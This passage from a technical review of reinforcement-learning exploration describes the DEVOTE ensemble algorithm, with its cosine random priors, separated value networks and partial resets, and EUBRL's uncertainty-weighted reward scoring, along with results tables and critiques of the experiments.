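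*Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes* (2024) combines separate and shared targets. It trains each member partly on its own target and partly on a common one, which keeps the members coherent. A third term in the loss pushes the members apart when the data allow it, so that they can't all settle on one solution.

### Three faults and their remedies

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, investigated why ensembles of Q-values explore well in some environments and poorly in others. They identified three faults and built an algorithm, DEVOTE, that addresses each one.

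Random prior functions should make ensemble members disagree where there is no data, but whether they do depends on the functions' shape. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that ordinary small random networks are almost straight lines over the range of a simple test problem. Two clusters of data are enough to determine a straight line, so the members also agree in the gap between the clusters, even where their predictions are wrong.

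DEVOTE uses a sum of 1,024 random cosine waves as the prior function instead. The frequencies are chosen so that the correlation between the function's values at two points a distance d apart is about

exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ is set by the engineer. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three, so data have almost no effect on the prior function's values farther away.

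The test used eight regression data sets, each with the middle third of one input held out. The AUROC measures how well the ensemble's spread separates familiar points from held-out points with large errors.

| Ensemble | AUROC | Correlation between spread and error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary random networks as priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

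The cosine priors worked best for identifying unfamiliar points, but bootstrap members gave a better indication of how large the errors were. An agent looking for new states mainly needs to identify unfamiliar points, while one that has to weigh a likely reward against its uncertainty also needs to know how large the errors are.

*Random priors that leak into the learning target.* With a prior function g, a member's Q-value is f + g, where only f is trainable. Substituting this into the Q-learning loss shows that f learns as if the reward were

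r + γ g(s′, a′) − g(s, a).

Suppose a step has zero reward, g is 0.8 before it and −0.5 after it, and γ = 0.9. The trainable network then learns from a false reward of −0.45 − 0.8 = −1.25. In an exact calculation, false rewards cause no error, because their discounted sum along a path is −g at the start, which is the correction f has to learn. But a neural network makes errors in fitting them, and these errors spread to other states through the targets.

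DEVOTE separates the tasks. A base network b learns the value from the real rewards alone. A second network c learns to cancel the prior function, so that g + c is close to zero for familiar actions and remains large for unfamiliar ones. A third network u learns the discounted sum of these remainders over future steps, using the loss

(γ(g + c + u)(s′, a′) − u(s, a))².

The networks c and u have a separate output for each member, while all members share b. If the remainder is zero now and 0.5 three steps ahead, u learns 0.9³ × 0.5 = 0.36, the same value that separate targets gave in the earlier example.

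To test this, Diaz-Bone and colleagues kept the agent's behaviour fixed and trained only the networks that estimate its value. On a task where a cart must swing up a pole, the separated version estimated the true values more accurately than ordinary Q-value training, and its spread identified unfamiliar states better. On a simulated running robot, it improved the spread only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

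As the agent explores, the bonus shifts away from familiar states, so the networks have to keep relearning where to send the agent. After long training on changing targets, many of a network's units become almost inactive and it learns more slowly. DEVOTE therefore partially resets the exploration policy and the network u every 250,000 steps by mixing in fresh random weights, but leaves the base network unchanged. With stronger resets, the agent visited more of a U-shaped maze. Inactive units don't fully explain the benefit of stronger resets, because moderate resets eliminated nearly all of these units and the agent still explored too little.

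### DEVOTE's results

The finished algorithm departs from the rule of mean plus spread. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that exploration improved when u added up the absolute values of the remainders. The exploration policy then maximises

b(s, a) + β × average over members of (u + |g + c|)(s, a).

Without the absolute values, remainders of opposite sign can cancel. For example, 100 independent remainders of +0.1 or −0.1 have a sum with a standard deviation of 1, but their absolute values add up to 10. DEVOTE's bonus is therefore closer to a count of the unfamiliar states ahead than to a posterior standard deviation, and it favours long paths through such states. To use β = 1 in every environment, DEVOTE divides the base value by a running estimate of its range.

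The experiments compared DEVOTE with four other agents, using five random seeds per environment. The first explored only through random variation in its actions. The second used random network distillation, which rewards the agent where a network fails to predict the output of a fixed random network. The third used ensemble sampling with ordinary random priors, and the fourth took its bonus from a learned model of the environment.

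| Environment | Training steps | Measure | DEVOTE's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, a 50 × 50 grid | 500,000 | States visited | Level with the best baseline |
| Spiral maze | 5 million | States visited | Best |
| Running robot | 5 million | States visited | Best |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 40 million | Reward | Best |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 40 million | Reward | Best |

In the last two environments, an easy reward leads the agent into a dead end. The four-legged robot earns reward for moving toward the goal, but a wall blocks the direct path, so the robot has to take a detour. Of the baselines, only random network distillation solved this task. Ensemble sampling did well in the spiral maze but helped little in the other two tests without rewards.

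These results support the claim that whether an ensemble's uncertainty is useful depends on the details of its training. Removing the cosine priors, the separate losses or the resets reduced exploration in the spiral maze and the running-robot task. But the baselines don't include Chen and colleagues' rule, mean plus spread on an ordinary ensemble of Q-values, so the experiments don't show how much DEVOTE improves on it. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also chose the length scale separately for each environment after a preliminary test of exploration. The best value was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 for the running robot, and the choice made a large difference in both. All the agents received exact measurements of their state, such as positions and speeds, so it is unclear whether a distance-based prior would work as well on images or text.

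### Weighting uncertainty against reward

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, question the practice of adding uncertainty to the estimated reward as a plain bonus. If the agent has hardly tried an action, its reward estimate is unreliable, but a bonus leaves that estimate at full weight. Errors in it then spread to the values of other states. They propose to score each action by

(1 − w) r + w U, with w = U / U_max,

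where r is the estimated reward, U the epistemic uncertainty about the action's reward and next state, and U_max the largest possible uncertainty. An agent that knows little about an action mostly follows the uncertainty, and one that knows a lot mostly follows the reward.

Suppose U_max is 2 and two actions both have an uncertainty of 1.6, with estimated rewards of 0 and 1. With a plain bonus, their scores are 1.6 and 2.6. With Ma and Lee's formula, w is 0.8 and the scores are 1.28 and 1.48. The formula shrinks the difference between the two unreliable estimates from 1 to 0.2, so the agent is less likely to neglect an action because of one bad result.

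The objection is weaker if the estimate is a posterior mean rather than a raw average, because the prior pulls unreliable estimates toward its own mean. In the two-arm example, arm B's single reward of 0.40 gave a posterior mean of only 0.20. Very weak priors pull estimates less, so the objection applies more strongly to them.

EUBRL replaces the reward with this score and solves the Bellman equation, so uncertainty about distant states affects earlier choices without an ensemble. Ma and Lee averaged the total reward over 500 runs of 1,000 steps on a standard five-state chain where actions sometimes have the opposite effect.

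| Method | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 3,078 |
| Thompson sampling | 3,158 |
| Bonus from posterior variance | 3,465 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 |

EUBRL's lead over the plain variance bonus is smaller than the standard error of either result, so this test doesn't show that weighting is better than adding. Both methods did much better than the agent with no bonus. Ma and Lee report a clearer advantage for EUBRL on larger problems with rare rewards, where it generally solved the task in fewer steps and more reliably than earlier methods.

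They also prove that its regret grows at nearly the best possible rate for a broad class of priors. For S states and A actions, their basic bound reaches that rate after about S³A/(1 − γ) steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 20 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, that is about 320,000 steps.

EUBRL can fail if it underestimates its uncertainty. Ma and Lee construct a two-armed bandit in which a confident but wrong prior makes the agent keep choosing the worse arm. Under one of the priors they consider, uncertainty depends partly on the sample variance of the rewards, which is zero when the rewards are constant. Bootstrap ensembles fail for a similar reason.

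All their experiments use small tables of states with exact posteriors. They mention ensembles as one way to estimate uncertainty in larger problems but didn't test this. An ensemble with too little spread could do more damage here than under the usual rule, because the spread determines both the size of the bonus and how much weight the agent gives its reward estimate.
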